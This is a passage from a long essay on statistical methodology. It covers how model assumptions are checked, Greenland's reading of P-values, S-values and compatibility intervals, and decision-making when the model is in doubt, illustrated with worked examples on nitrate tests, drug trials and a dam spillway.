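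Sometimes the data contain no trace of the problem. Hennig considers a model in which 99% of the observed changes in blood pressure follow a normal distribution and the other 1% are increases of 100. If the centre of the normal part is about −1, the average change is zero. A trial with 50 patients has a 61% chance of including nobody from the 1%. If it includes none, its data come from an exactly normal distribution, and no check of those data could reveal that the average change in the population is zero. The researcher can ignore the increases if they are recording errors, but if they are real reactions to the treatment, they are its most important effect.

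David Freedman (2009), in *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives*, proves that tests of a model's assumptions have little power unless the analyst can narrow down how the assumptions might fail. In particular, no test can rule out every form of dependence.

A simple example (not Freedman's proof) shows why. Suppose a machine prints the results of 100 coin tosses, and a test of independence rejects 5% of all possible sequences. The machine actually tosses only once. On heads it prints a fixed sequence that begins with heads, and on tails it prints the same sequence with every result reversed. Each printed toss has a 50% chance of heads, but the first determines all the others. There is one such machine for every pair of opposite sequences. Since the test rejects 5% of sequences, at most 10% of the pairs contain a rejected sequence. The test therefore has no power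 against at least 90% of the machines, and its average power over all of them is 5%, the same as its false alarm rate.

The best reply to Freedman is that nobody expects to meet such a machine. Tests can have excellent power against faults that researchers have reason to suspect, such as a trend, a curve or errors that carry over from one year to the next. But less regular dependence does occur. Hennig mentions psychological studies in which a participant occasionally talks to someone who has not yet taken the test. This can strongly affect the second person's answers without leaving a regular pattern in the data, so the researcher has to ask participants whether they talked, or keep them apart.

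In *Limits of Econometrics*, Freedman thinks researchers should probably report diagnostics more often, but he expects diagnostics to work only when the breakdown is fairly local and has a technical fix. He sees no way to infer the right model from the data without strong prior theory to limit the possible models.

A model can also pass every test of fit even if a coefficient doesn't measure what the researcher wants to know, as the electricity equation without floor area shows. Spanos (2019), in *Foundational Issues in Statistical Modeling*, separates a model's statistical premises from its substantive ones so that researchers can tell which caused an error. The electricity equation is statistically adequate because it correctly describes how electricity use varies with income. The error is the substantive claim that this variation is the effect of income at a given floor area.

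### Checking first, testing afterwards

Many textbooks advise researchers to test the assumptions first and choose the main test based on the result. That makes the check part of a data-dependent procedure, like the economist's rule for dropping floor area. Hennig calls one consequence the misspecification paradox. Suppose the data are normal and a test for normality rejects 5% of such datasets. The datasets that pass are a selected group, so they no longer follow exactly the distribution that the main test assumes.

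Spanos considers this harmless because the check and the main test address different questions. He is right in some cases. With normal data, for example, the standardised residuals are independent of the sample average and standard deviation, so a check based on the residuals has no effect on the error rate of a t-test. The economist's check was harmful because the floor-area and income estimates had a correlation of −0.9.

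Independence makes a check safe when the assumptions hold, but it does not show that the check is useful when they fail. Shamsudheen and Hennig (2019), in *Should we test the model assumptions before running a model-based test?*, therefore studied the whole procedure. They simulated pairs of groups with 20 and 30 members and compared four methods. Welch's t-test compares averages and assumes normality. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test compares ranks and does not. The combined method uses Welch's test if the data pass a 5% test of normality, and the rank test otherwise. The fourth method is a permutation test of the difference in averages. The table gives the share of datasets in which each method missed a real difference:

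| Distribution of the data | Welch's t-test | Rank test | Combined | Permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 9.2% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Heavy-tailed (t with 3 degrees of freedom) | 41.3% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 41.4% |
| Exponential | 33.9% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 44.7% |
| Mildly skewed | 8.7% | 7.8% | 7.4% | 7.8% |

With heavy-tailed data, which contain more extreme values than normal data, checking for normality usually helped because the procedure switched to the rank test. With exponential data, the check did harm. The normality test correctly detected that the data were not normal, but the procedure then switched to a test that missed 49% of the real differences, while the other test missed 34%. The choice should depend on which main test works better, and a normality test does not show that.

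The combined method also rejected true hypotheses slightly too often, up to 5.3% of the time, while the other three methods stayed below 5%. A researcher who expects data to be normal half the time, heavy-tailed a quarter of the time and mildly skewed a quarter of the time would miss 12.5% of real differences with the combined method, 13.0% with the rank test and 16.4% with Welch's test.

Earlier studies that Shamsudheen and Hennig review are often more critical. When two groups may have different variances, most researchers who studied the question advise against testing for it, because Welch's test works almost as well as the standard t-test when the variances are equal and much better when they are not. Schucany and Ng found that for several non-normal distributions, the error rate of a t-test was further from 5% among samples that had passed a normality test than among all samples, and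 the gap grew with the sample size. But King and Giles found that in regression, a procedure that first tested for errors that carry over in time performed about as well as the better of the two main tests, whether or not there was any carry-over.

Shamsudheen and Hennig think that many of these studies were too pessimistic, because they looked at valid and invalid assumptions separately, whereas a check is supposed to tell the two situations apart. Suppose the standard test has 10 percentage points more power when its assumptions hold, and the alternative has 20 points more when they fail. If the assumptions hold in two-thirds of datasets, the two tests have the same average power. A check that rejects 5% of the good datasets and 65% of the bad ones then adds

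(0.10 × 0.20)/(0.10 + 0.20) × (0.65 − 0.05) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points of power. The formula requires the check to be independent of both main tests, though approximate independence is enough for some gain. If one main test is nearly as good as the other everywhere, there is little to gain from checking. The gain also shrinks if the check cannot detect the violations that do damage, which is why several of the studies recommend running it at a level above 5%, such as 15% or 20%.

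Researchers with a randomized treatment can avoid part of the problem. In a study of survival times, Campbell and Dean shuffled the treatment labels and repeated the whole procedure each time, including the preliminary check. This restored the correct error rate, because the shuffled results reflect the effects of both the check and the main test. Cavaliere (2026) proposes a diagnostic based on the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to see how much an estimate varies. The diagnostic compares the resampled estimates with the normal distribution that a valid model would imply. It checks the approximation that the researcher relies on rather than the shape of the raw data, and it is designed not to distort the later test.

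### Can testing correct its own premises?

Mayo and Spanos make the strongest case for misspecification testing, their term for testing a model's assumptions. Mayo borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's claim that induction "not only corrects its conclusions, it even corrects its premises". She argues that researchers correct their premises in statistics by testing the model's assumptions with simple significance tests and revising the model when it fails, as Neyman did with the larvae. The final model has to be accurate enough that the stated error rates are close to the real ones, but it does not have to be true.

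Mayo counts a passed test as evidence for a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. She calls this standard severity, and Spanos also applies it to specification searches. A single test of an assumption rarely meets the standard, because the test relies on other assumptions. A test for normality, for example, assumes that the observations are independent. Mayo therefore recommends testing independence and stability over time first, and using several tests that would fail for different reasons.

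Spanos adds that replication cannot replace checking the model. He describes two datasets of 100 observations each, with averages of 32.1 and 32.8 and similar confidence intervals. He expects 51 runs from independent observations. The first series has 50, but the second has only 32 and so does not look independent. This makes the second interval untrustworthy, even though it agrees with the first.

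Shamsudheen and Hennig object that they know of no results on how severe these assumption tests are. Nobody has written down Spanos's full process of testing and revising as a fixed procedure, so nobody can simulate it to find its error rates. Spanos warns against treating a pass as proof of the assumption. He says that missing a false assumption is a more serious error than a false alarm, which the researcher can still discover when revising the model.

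By Mayo's own criterion, a pass counts only against faults that the test would probably have caught. The farmer's check was a severe test for a curve as pronounced as the true one, but not of the quadratic against the curve that levels off. No test of independence is severe against Freedman's unrestricted alternatives. Self-correction therefore works well only for faults that someone has thought of and that leave a pattern in the data. A researcher who reports a passed check should name the faults it would probably have caught.

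### Gelman's Bayesian version

Andrew Gelman treats model checking as central to Bayesian statistics, where it was long unwelcome. Mayo quotes him recalling a 1991 Bayesian conference where he went from poster to poster and found that the presenters considered checks of fit illegitimate. They saw a model as a statement of personal belief, which data could update but not refute.

Box had already explained what is wrong with relying on updating alone. Bayes's theorem divides probability only among the models the analyst considers. Suppose an analyst considers three models and ends up with probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The third looks almost certain, but a fourth model that nobody thought of might be a thousand times more probable than the third.

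Hennig gives an example in which updating cannot correct the model. A Bayesian assumes that the order of a series of ones and zeros is irrelevant, then observes 50 ones, 50 zeros, 50 ones and 23 zeros. Anyone looking at the series would expect another zero. But with a uniform prior for the share of ones, the Bayesian's updated probability that the next digit is a one is 101/175, or 58%. The Bayesian could not learn from more data of this kind that order matters, because the model assumes it doesn't. A check on the number of runs would expose the problem immediately.

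Gelman fits a Bayesian model, uses it to predict what data should look like, and changes it when the predictions fail. He does not assign probabilities to whole models, because those probabilities can depend heavily on details of the priors that no data can test. Brian Haig notes in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig and colleagues, 2019) that Gelman considers his approach close to Mayo's.

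Some Bayesians object that checks of this kind break the likelihood principle, which says that only the observed data should affect an inference. A P-value also depends on data that might have occurred but did not. Box replied that the principle applies while the analyst temporarily accepts the model, but not while the model is in doubt. Mayo finds this puzzling. She asks why it should matter during checking that a procedure could easily have misled the analyst, but not afterwards.

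Hennig supports Gelman's approach but points out a practical weakness. In a simple Bayesian model, one parameter value generates all the data, so the analyst can check the prior against at most one draw, which is not observed exactly. The laboratory can learn a great deal about the instrument's scatter from the waterworks' 25 readings, but they all come from a single tank. To check whether nitrate levels vary around 50 with a standard deviation of 4, it would need accurate records from many comparable tanks.

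## P-values and intervals read as measures of compatibility

Greenland suggests that researchers who still doubt a model after checking it should report the usual numbers but claim less for them. In his 2023 paper, he argues that statisticians use the name "P-value" for two different quantities. One is a by-product of a decision rule and is only as good as the rule's error rates. The other describes how far the data are from a model's predictions, and it stays correct even if the model is false.

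Greenland calls the descriptive quantity a divergence P-value. It goes back to Karl Pearson's goodness-of-fit test. The analyst chooses a measure of the distance between the data and the closest prediction the model allows, then works out the distribution this distance would have if the model were right. The P-value is the share of that distribution at or beyond the observed distance. Greenland compares it to a percentile on a college admissions exam, which ranks an applicant's score among all scores but does not determine whether the college should admit them.

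The decision P-value comes from Neyman and Pearson's theory. It is the smallest error rate α at which their most powerful rule would reject the hypothesis, given the data.

Both definitions give 0.046 for the claim that the waterworks' tank contains exactly 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre. Textbooks rarely distinguish the two definitions because they agree in most everyday problems, but they can disagree when the hypothesis covers a range of values.

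### One reading on the boundary

Suppose the supplier promises only that the nitrate is from 40 to 60. The laboratory takes a single reading, with the usual standard deviation of 10, and gets 60. (This adapts Greenland's example of a mean within one standard deviation of zero.) The reading is within the promised range, so its distance from the hypothesis is zero and the divergence P-value is 1.

A decision theorist wants a rule that rejects the promise when the reading is too far from 50 in either direction. The error rate must not exceed α for any true value in the range, and the worst case is a true value at the edge, such as 60. In that case, the probability of a reading at least as far from 50 as the observed one is

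P(reading ≥ 60) + P(reading ≤ 40) = 0.500 + 0.023 = 0.523

This is the decision P-value, which is correct for its purpose but strange as a description of the data. If the supplier had promised exactly 60, both P-values would have been 1. The decision P-value is therefore 1 for "exactly 60" and 0.523 for "between 40 and 60", although the second claim must be true if the first is.

Greenland requires a descriptive measure to have what he calls subset coherence, meaning that a hypothesis must never have a lower P-value than a narrower hypothesis it contains. Mark Schervish showed in 1996 that decision P-values can violate this. If the reading is 79, the decision P-value is 0.029 for the range 40 to 60 and 0.057 for exactly 60. At the 5% level, the laboratory would reject the claim that the nitrate is between 40 and 60 but not the claim that it is 60. The divergence P-value is 0.057 for both,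 because 60 is the value in the range closest to the reading.

The divergence P-value is coherent, but a test based on it rejects less often. If the true value is exactly 60, half of all readings fall below it, and nearly all of those have a divergence P-value of 1. A laboratory that rejects the promise whenever the divergence P-value is 0.05 or less will then wrongly reject it only 2.5% of the time, half the rate it was willing to accept. It will also miss more broken promises than it would with the decision P-value. In an example from Greenland, the test's power falls from 80% to 71%. An inspector who tests thousands of tanks would have good reason to use the decision P-value to avoid that loss.

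The optimal rule looks worse when the supplier has to prove the promise, so that the hypothesis under test is that the level lies outside the promised range. The most powerful 5% rule then declares the promise proved if the single reading falls between about 49 and 51. Yet a reading of 50 is only one standard deviation from a level of 60, and the divergence P-value for the hypothesis is 0.32. Many researchers instead use a procedure that requires the reading to be clearly above 40 and clearly below 60. With one reading this noisy, that procedure can never prove the promise at the 5% level. Decision theorists consider this lack of power a defect, while Greenland thinks it correctly reflects how little can be learned from such a reading.

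### Four heads in a row

Even a coherent P-value is on an awkward scale. P-values of 0.90 and 0.9999 both indicate almost no conflict with the model, while 0.10 and 0.0001 are very different, although the gap between the numbers is about the same. Rafi and Greenland (2020), in *Semantic and cognitive tools to aid statistical science*, recommend converting P-values to S-values, or surprisals:

S = −log₂(P)

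S-values are measured in bits. The probability of getting only heads in s tosses of a fair coin is (1/2)^s, which has an S-value of s. A P-value of 0.05 is 4.3 bits, so it is slightly more surprising than four heads in four tosses. Few people would accuse someone of using a biased coin on that evidence, and particle physicists require nearly 22 bits before they announce a discovery. Greenland repeats an anecdote in which Fisher said he regretted ever mentioning 0.05. P-values of 0.025 and 0.10 each differ from 0.05 by one bit. The factor of two that can separate a divergence P-value from a decision P-value is also one bit, which is why Greenland thinks little is lost by using the divergence P-value for description.

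The number of bits depends on the test as well as the data. In the migraine trial, the t-test's P-value of 0.003 is 8.4 bits against the hypothesis that the drug does nothing, while the permutation test's 1/70 is 6.1 bits. Both tests use the same data, so the extra two bits come from the t-test's additional assumptions, such as a normal distribution.

S-values from independent studies can be added, but the total tends to grow with the number of studies even when every assumption is correct. Each study then adds 1.44 bits on average, so ten studies of a true hypothesis will typically add up to about 14 bits against it. An S-value also does not measure the size of an effect. Rovetta's *S-values and Surprisal Intervals to Replace P-values and Confidence Intervals* gives the example of a dieter who loses one gram a day for 100 days. Such a steady loss would be very surprising if the diet did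 nothing, but the dieter is only 100 grams lighter.

A 95% confidence interval can be read the same way, as the set of values with less than 4.3 bits against them. Greenland calls this a compatibility interval because it shows which values are most compatible with the data under the background assumptions. Fisher used the word similarly in 1935, when he asked which hypotheses about phosphate fertilizer were compatible with the observed yields. This definition does not refer to repeated samples, so it still applies when the analyst cannot vouch for the interval's coverage.

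### What the clock says

In *Connecting Simple and Precise P-values to Complex and Ambiguous Realities*, Greenland (2023) replies to comments on his paper and compares his reading of statistics to saying "my clock says it's 4pm" instead of "it is 4pm". The first statement is true even if the clock is wrong.

Greenland and Rafi call this reading unconditional. For example, a researcher would conclude that either the study is invalid or the drug works, rather than that the drug works if the study is valid. The arithmetic is the same, but the researcher is now testing the background assumptions instead of taking them for granted.

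For the tank, the 4.4 bits are evidence against the combination of the supplier's figure and all the background assumptions. Even if the supplier's figure were correct, a calibration error of 3 units would typically produce about 167 bits in 2,500 readings.

A large P-value doesn't support the hypothesis either. One toss that lands heads is perfectly compatible with a fair coin, but it isn't evidence that the coin is fair. If two groups in a drug trial have identical results, the data are perfectly compatible with a drug that does nothing, and equally compatible with a drug that works and an assistant who altered the records. Fraud of that kind may be unlikely, but doctors relied for years on 21 reported trials that never took place. To show that the data support the hypothesis, a researcher has to rule out rival explanations, which can't be done with the P-value.

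Particle physicists can often justify a conditional reading because they put so much effort into checking and calibrating their equipment. Greenland and Rafi think researchers in medicine and the social sciences have copied the physicists' wording without the same control over their studies.

### Antidepressants and autism

In 2017 Brown and colleagues reported a study of women who filled prescriptions for serotonergic antidepressants during pregnancy. About 2% of the children from these 2,837 pregnancies were later diagnosed with autism spectrum disorder. In a first analysis, which adjusted for characteristics such as the mother's age, income and psychiatric history, they were diagnosed at 1.59 times the rate of other children, with a 95% interval from 1.17 to 2.17.

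The researchers then adjusted again, using a score that summarises many recorded characteristics. The ratio rose slightly, to 1.61, but the interval widened to 0.997–2.59. Because the interval now included 1, they concluded that the drugs were "not associated" with autism, although they added that they could not rule out a causal relationship. News reports repeated that there was no link.

Rafi and Greenland recalculated the second analysis for several hypotheses:

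| Hypothetical ratio of rates | P-value | Bits against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0000016 | 19.3 |
| 1 (no association) | 0.0505 | 4.3 |
| 1.61 (the estimate) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.373 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 0.0000033 | 18.2 |

The data are more compatible with a doubled rate than with an equal rate. They give about three more bits of information against an equal rate, as much as three heads in a row would give against a coin being fair. Rafi and Greenland would have reported that a 61% higher rate remained after adjustment, and that every hypothesis from no increase to a 160% increase had a P-value above 0.05. They would have called the result imprecise but consistent with earlier studies, which had found an increase of about 70%. They would also have warned that uncontrolled biases might explain some or all of the association.

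This is better than "not associated". The evidence against equal rates fell from about 8 bits in the first analysis to 4 in the second, but the estimate did not move towards 1. A lower limit of 1.003 instead of 0.997 would have reversed the published conclusion with almost no change in the data.

Rafi and Greenland stress that every ratio from 1 to 2.58 is more compatible with the data than no association, and Greenland (2026) still makes much the same point in *Reforming Statistics*. This proves less than it seems to, because the range depends only on the estimate, 1.61. On the logarithmic scale used in the calculation, 1 and 2.59 (1.61 squared) are equally far from 1.61. A tiny study with the same estimate and an interval from 0.23 to 11 would allow the same statement, with only 0.7 bits against equal rates. The argument against "not associated" has to rest on the 4.3 bits and on the earlier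 studies.

The figure of 4.3 bits also depends on the assumption that the adjustment removed all the bias. Suppose women who took the drugs had more severe depression than their records showed, and this alone multiplied the ratio by 1.2. The corrected ratio would be 1.34, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.16, and there would be 2.1 bits against a drug with no effect. Readers can learn from the unconditional wording that bias is possible, but they need a bias analysis to see how much it could matter.

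### When someone searched for the model

Although a search ruins a P-value's error rate, Greenland says that the P-value still describes a discrepancy between the data and the final model. David Freedman's table of random numbers is a good test of this claim. After Freedman kept the 15 most promising of 50 useless predictors, his second regression had a P-value of 0.0005, or 11 bits. On the unconditional reading, these bits count against the joint claim that none of the predictors matters and that nobody picked them for their low P-values. That reading is correct, because Freedman did pick them that way. But readers who do not know about the search will probably conclude that some of the predictors matter.

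Searching for a model that fits well makes the P-value harder to interpret. Suppose an analyst tries ten wrong models, and each has an even chance of passing a 5% test of fit. If the tests are independent, at least one model passes 99.9% of the time. The analyst reports that model with its large P-value. The distance between the data and the model is calculated correctly, but the reference distribution applies to one model chosen in advance, not to the best of ten, so the P-value reflects the success of the search more than the quality of the model.

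Greenland accepts that the usual test of fit cannot detect this. If the search followed fixed steps, the analyst can simulate the whole search many times and use the results as the reference distribution. When nobody can reconstruct the search, he suggests looking for data that fit too well. Suppose the moth larvae had matched the Poisson model so closely that Pearson's total was 0.1 instead of 26.6. The usual P-value would be 0.99, but a total that small occurs in fewer than 1% of datasets if the model is right. In 1936, Fisher used this kind of evidence to argue that someone had adjusted Gregor Mendel's inheritance data to agree with Mendel's theory.

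Greenland therefore recommends counting both tails of the distribution, unless the design of the study rules out an artificially good fit. Gasbarra objects in *Discussion on the SJS invited paper by Sander Greenland* (2023) that any departure from the median would then count as evidence against the model to some degree. The recommendation also conflicts with Greenland's requirement that data which match the model perfectly should have a P-value of 1, because counting both tails gives a perfect match a P-value of 0. Greenland can defend both positions by saying that they concern different measures, distance from the prediction and distance from the usual amount of noise. But then a reader can't interpret a P-value near 1 without knowing which measure the analyst used.

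### A description of what?

The descriptive reading is so cautious that it may tell us nothing useful. If the 25 nitrate figures copied from reports on different water supplies averaged 54, Greenland's definition would still give a P-value of 0.046. That P-value would correctly describe where the average lies in a certain normal distribution, but nobody would have any reason to care about that distribution.

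Vos (2023) uses a lottery to make the related point that a P-value is always a rank but is a probability only if the sampling was random. Four machines each hold eight balls, numbered 0 to 7, and release one ball. The highest possible total is 28, and only one of the 4,096 combinations produces it. If air mixes the balls thoroughly, a total of 28 has a probability of 1/4,096, and anyone who sees it has good reason to doubt that it came from this lottery. If someone picked the balls by hand, 28 is still the most extreme total, but its probability could be anything.

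Greenland largely agrees in his reply. He says that P-values are interpretable in context only when they come from a causal account of how the data arose, such as randomization, and reliable only when public records of the physical process support that account. His proposal therefore does not justify the models that Stark calls ungrounded. It is most useful when a model has some connection to the process but its details are in doubt.

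Even then, the description can be of something other than the raw data. In the farmer's straight-line fit, the 19 standard errors measure the distance between a sloping line and a flat one, and neither line matches the curved yields.

A summary without a conclusion can still help someone later. Suppose the waterworks reports an average of 54 with a standard error of 2 and lists its assumptions. If an engineer discovers a year later that calibration errors have a standard deviation of 3, the engineer can recalculate the P-value as 0.27, which reduces the information against the supplier's figure from 4.4 bits to 1.9. The engineer could not make this correction if the report had said only "statistically significant".

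Rovetta (2025), in *On the Ambiguities of Incompatibility in Frequentist Inference*, also values description as a lasting record for later decisions. He imagines a drug trial in which the risk of a severe side effect is 0.63 times the risk without the drug, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.00. The hypothesis that the drug raises the risk by 20% lies outside the interval, and its S-value is about 7 bits of information against it. Whether that is enough to dismiss the danger depends on the consequences of a false sense of safety, the consequences of abandoning a good drug, and how far the developer trusts the model, none of which the S-value includes. Greenland likewise says that decisions need further inputs, such as losses, but someone still has to decide whether to release the water today.

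### Do P-values measure evidence?

Greenland wrote his paper partly in reply to the statistician Michael Lavine. In *P-values don't measure evidence* (2024, in press by 2022), Lavine uses several examples to reject the common description of P-values as measures of evidence. Lakens takes the same position in *Why p-values should be interpreted as p-values* (2021) and cites Richard Royall, who held that evidence always compares one hypothesis with another.

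Suppose the water in the tank can only have come from one of two sources, with nitrate levels of 50 and 60. The data, which average 54, are 12 times as probable under a level of 50 as under 60. An analyst who has to name the source should therefore choose the one with 50, even though its P-value of 0.046 sounds like evidence against it.

If the analyst tests both hypotheses, as Greenland and Rafi recommend, Greenland's approach also favours 50, with 4.4 bits against 50 and 8.5 bits against 60. The P-values also show that the data fit neither source well, so perhaps the water came from a third source or the instrument is faulty. The likelihood ratio of 12 can't suggest this, because it only ranks the two hypotheses against each other. Both methods are useful, and a P-value for only one hypothesis is a poor substitute for either comparison.

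*To P or not to P* (2013) takes a middle position by treating a P-value as an index to a whole likelihood function, which shows how strongly the data support each possible effect. In one simulated setting, a P-value of 0.01 supports an effect of 1.5 standard deviations about 17 times as strongly as it supports no effect. P-values are therefore still linked to evidence, but the evidence is in the likelihood function, and calculating that function requires a model the analyst trusts under the alternatives as well as the null hypothesis.

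Lavine (2023), in *Comments on Divergence vs. Decision P-values*, welcomed Greenland's distinction but questioned whether anything can measure evidence against a model without regard to alternatives. In one of his examples, an observation between 0 and 1 is likely to fall near either end under the model, with only an 8% probability of falling between 0.1 and 0.9. The single observation is 0.5, which is also the model's mean. If the analyst measures distance from the mean, the distance is zero and the P-value is 1, even though observations in the middle are rare under the model.

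Greenland replied that a distance based on likelihood gives a P-value of 0.08, or 3.6 bits, which seems reasonable. He conceded that his paper should have discussed such cases. Compatibility by one measure does not guarantee compatibility by another, just as trousers of the right length may not fit at the waist. He also conceded that it is a mistake to say P-values need no alternatives, because the analyst has to choose a measure that is sensitive to the faults that matter. This brings him closer to Lavine, but they still disagree about whether evidence against a model requires a precise rival. The poor fit of both water sources is a good reason to side with Greenland on that point, provided that "evidence" means a sign that the model is wrong and not a measure of how far to believe an alternative.

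### Confidence, uncertainty or compatibility

The name of the interval has been controversial from the start. When Neyman presented confidence intervals to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934, Arthur Bowley said he was not sure that the confidence was not a "confidence trick". In 2019 the medical journal *BMJ* published a debate between Gelman and Greenland, in *Are confidence intervals better termed “uncertainty intervals”?*

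Gelman preferred the term "uncertainty interval". He argued that people read "95% confidence" as a 95% probability that the true value is inside the interval. He also found it awkward to explain why a wide confidence interval means less confidence, whereas a wide uncertainty interval naturally means more uncertainty. The word also fits forecasts, where analysts carry their uncertainty about a model's coefficients into predictions. He thought that expressing uncertainty was the most legitimate purpose of an interval.

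Greenland objected that a conventional interval leaves out uncertainty about confounding, measurement, selection and the choice of model. He called the new name "uncertainty laundering", a phrase he took from Gelman himself. The vaccine surveys support his objection, since Delphi–Facebook's very narrow intervals reflected almost none of the real uncertainty. It would have been true to say that the survey's estimate was highly compatible with the responses if people who answered resembled those who did not, and that wording would have drawn attention to the faulty assumption.

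Gelman's term "uncertainty interval" suits a different kind of interval from the one the standard formula gives. He wants analysts to use whatever methods best capture the uncertainty, and he acknowledges that there can be good reasons to think the true value lies outside a conventional interval. Andridge's much wider intervals for the same surveys allowed for biased response, so "uncertainty interval" would be a fair name for them. Using the term for a standard interval would wrongly imply that someone had made that kind of allowance.

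"Compatibility" is also ambiguous. Rovetta points out that if a model is true, any result it allows is fully compatible with it, however rare. Conflict arises only when the analyst does not know whether the model is true and has to judge how much improbability to tolerate. The analyst can calculate the 4.3 bits but must judge whether that is high or low. Someone merely curious about a coin might become suspicious after four or five heads in a row, while someone with a lot to lose from a false accusation might wait for seven or eight.

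Calling everything inside a 95% interval "highly compatible" brings back the 5% cutoff under another name. Rafi and Greenland reduce the problem by recommending several intervals or a graph of P-values for all possible effects. For the antidepressant study, the 75% interval runs from 1.22 to 2.13 and the 99% interval from 0.86 to 3.01. Readers who see these alongside the 95% interval are less likely to treat an interval's edge as a boundary between true and false.

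### Whether new words change how people read

Greenland favors the new vocabulary partly because he and Rafi believe that the words "significance" and "confidence" encourage errors that more modest words would discourage. This is plausible, but they acknowledged in 2020 that there was "scant empirical evidence" that any reform, including theirs, improves reporting unless editors and reviewers enforce it. Their own encouragement came from informal classroom observations, and they asked for formal experiments.

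Gelman (2017), in *Statistical Significance and the Dichotomization of Evidence*, presents a study by McShane and Gal, who found that even statisticians tend to interpret evidence differently depending on whether a P-value falls above or below 0.05. This finding does not show that "compatible" would work better than the language of significance. Readers could easily take "highly compatible with the data" to mean "probably true", the same mistake many make about confidence intervals.

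McShane and Gal also found, as Rovetta mentions in his paper on surprisal intervals, that researchers relied less on the cutoff when they had to make a decision based on the evidence, especially one with personal consequences. This complicates the case for leaving decisions out, because asking readers what they would do may help them see gradations in the evidence, whatever the interval is called.

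Few readers may have seen the new terms. Hennig (2024), in *Statistical tests in five random research papers of 2024*, looked at five recent papers from one journal. Four contained statistical tests, but none used S-values, Bayesian analysis or any other proposed alternative. Hennig notes that such a small sample does not represent science in general.

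## Taking a decision when the model is in doubt

A medicines agency has to decide whether to approve a drug, and if it waits for a better trial, patients stay on the old treatment. The descriptive summaries that Greenland recommends, such as the S-value, do not set the threshold for approval, and outsiders can criticise that threshold more easily if the agency states it.

### Tests as rules of behaviour

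Neyman thought that research generally ends in a choice of this kind, whether or not the researcher admits it. *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science* (Neyman, 1957) takes an example from Fisher's textbook about inherited traits in mice. Fisher found a P-value below 0.01 and wrote that the departures from the expected proportions were "not fortuitous". Neyman objected that this does not follow, because a correct model produces such a P-value in about one experiment in a hundred. In Neyman's view, Fisher had taken a calculated risk and resolved to behave as if some kinds of mice survived better than others. Neyman called this an "act of will", and named the practice inductive behaviour to distinguish it from reasoning.

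If a conclusion is an action, it makes sense to judge the rule that produces such actions. A rule fixed in advance stops a company from choosing its criterion after seeing the results, and an agency that handles hundreds of applications can judge the rule by how often it goes wrong. Neyman compared the users of such rules to a crook who loads a die and tosses it many times before betting, and to an insurer with mortality tables, because both can plan using a stable frequency they have measured.

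Neyman left the choice of error rate to the investigator, and Lakens and many co-authors have argued that researchers should justify it for each study instead of using 5% out of habit. The habit persists in medicine. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, complains that trials allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing a better one, although nothing in the theory of testing justifies the difference. These conventional rates also stay the same however much patients lose when an error occurs.

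The convention can lead to large losses. Suppose a trial estimates how many symptom-free days a month a drug adds, with a standard error of 1 day. A one-sided 5% test approves the drug if the estimate exceeds 1.645 days. The regret of a decision is the benefit lost by not making the best decision given the drug's true effect, so the rule's expected regret is the probability of an error multiplied by the size of that effect. If a drug really adds 1.45 days, the test fails to approve it 58% of the time, an expected regret of 0.84 days per patient. That is the worst case for beneficial drugs, while the worst case for harmful drugs is only 0.008 days. The 5% rule would balance these two worst cases for a regulator who considered a day of harm about 100 times as bad as a day of lost benefit. A regulator who weighed them equally could approve any drug with a positive estimate, which would reduce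 the largest expected regret to 0.17 days.

A lenient rule could encourage companies to submit useless drugs, which is a fair reason for some strictness. But every figure in this comparison holds only if the estimate is centred on the benefit future patients will get. If trial patients benefit by one day more than later patients, the 5% test approves a worthless drug 26% of the time.

### Averaging over several models

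Bayesian model averaging is the most direct way to bring doubt about the model into a decision. The analyst gives each candidate model M a prior probability and updates it with the data:

P(M | data) = P(data | M) × P(M) / Σ P(data | M′) × P(M′)

The sum runs over all the candidates M′. The analyst then averages the loss from each action over the models:

expected loss = Σ P(M | data) × loss under M

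Suppose engineers have to decide whether to enlarge a dam's spillway, the channel that lets floodwater past, at a cost of $20 million. They have three models of the river. The table shows the expected loss under each model over the next 50 years, including the cost of the work, and the regret, all in millions of dollars:

| Model of the floods | Loss if they keep the spillway | Loss if they enlarge it | Regret of keeping | Regret of enlarging |
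|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild: the present spillway copes | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| Moderate: only a larger one copes | 150 | 40 | 110 | 0 |
| Extreme: neither copes | 300 | 320 | 0 | 20 |

The engineers start by giving the three models equal probabilities. If the flood records are 45 times as probable under the mild model and 4 times as probable under the moderate model as they are under the extreme one, the updated probabilities are 90% for the mild model, 8% for the moderate and 2% for the extreme. The expected loss is then 27 for keeping the spillway and 36.6 for enlarging it, so they keep it. An engineer who initially thought the moderate model three times as probable as either of the others would put it at 21% after the update and would enlarge the spillway. The choice changes when the moderate model's probability passes 15%.

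Averaging over the models is better than acting on the favourite as if it were certain, because it lets an improbable model with large losses affect the decision. But averaging fails when every candidate is wrong, as Box's warning about unlisted models implies. Suppose a floodgate sticks in 20 of 100 trials, and one model gives a 10% chance of sticking while the other gives 40%. If both models start with a probability of 50%, the first ends with 99%, although its predicted rate is half the observed one. More data at the same rate make the analyst surer of this less bad model, and after 80 failures in 400 trials the odds in its favour exceed 100 million to one.

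An analyst could add a candidate labelled "none of the above", but could not calculate how probable the data are under an unspecified model. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe how Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent modelled the Federal Reserve of the 1960s and 1970s as averaging over three theories of the economy. Cogley and Sargent gave two of the theories a prior probability of 1% each because economists had not yet developed them when the analysis began, but a real central banker in 1959 could not have included those theories at all.

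### Guarding against the worst case

A decision-maker who has no credible probabilities for the models can look for an action that does tolerably well under all of them. There are two main versions. The minimax rule chooses the action a whose largest loss is smallest:

minimise over a: max over M of L(a, M)

The minimax-regret rule does the same with regret, where b stands for any available action:

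minimise over a: max over M of [L(a, M) − min over b of L(b, M)]

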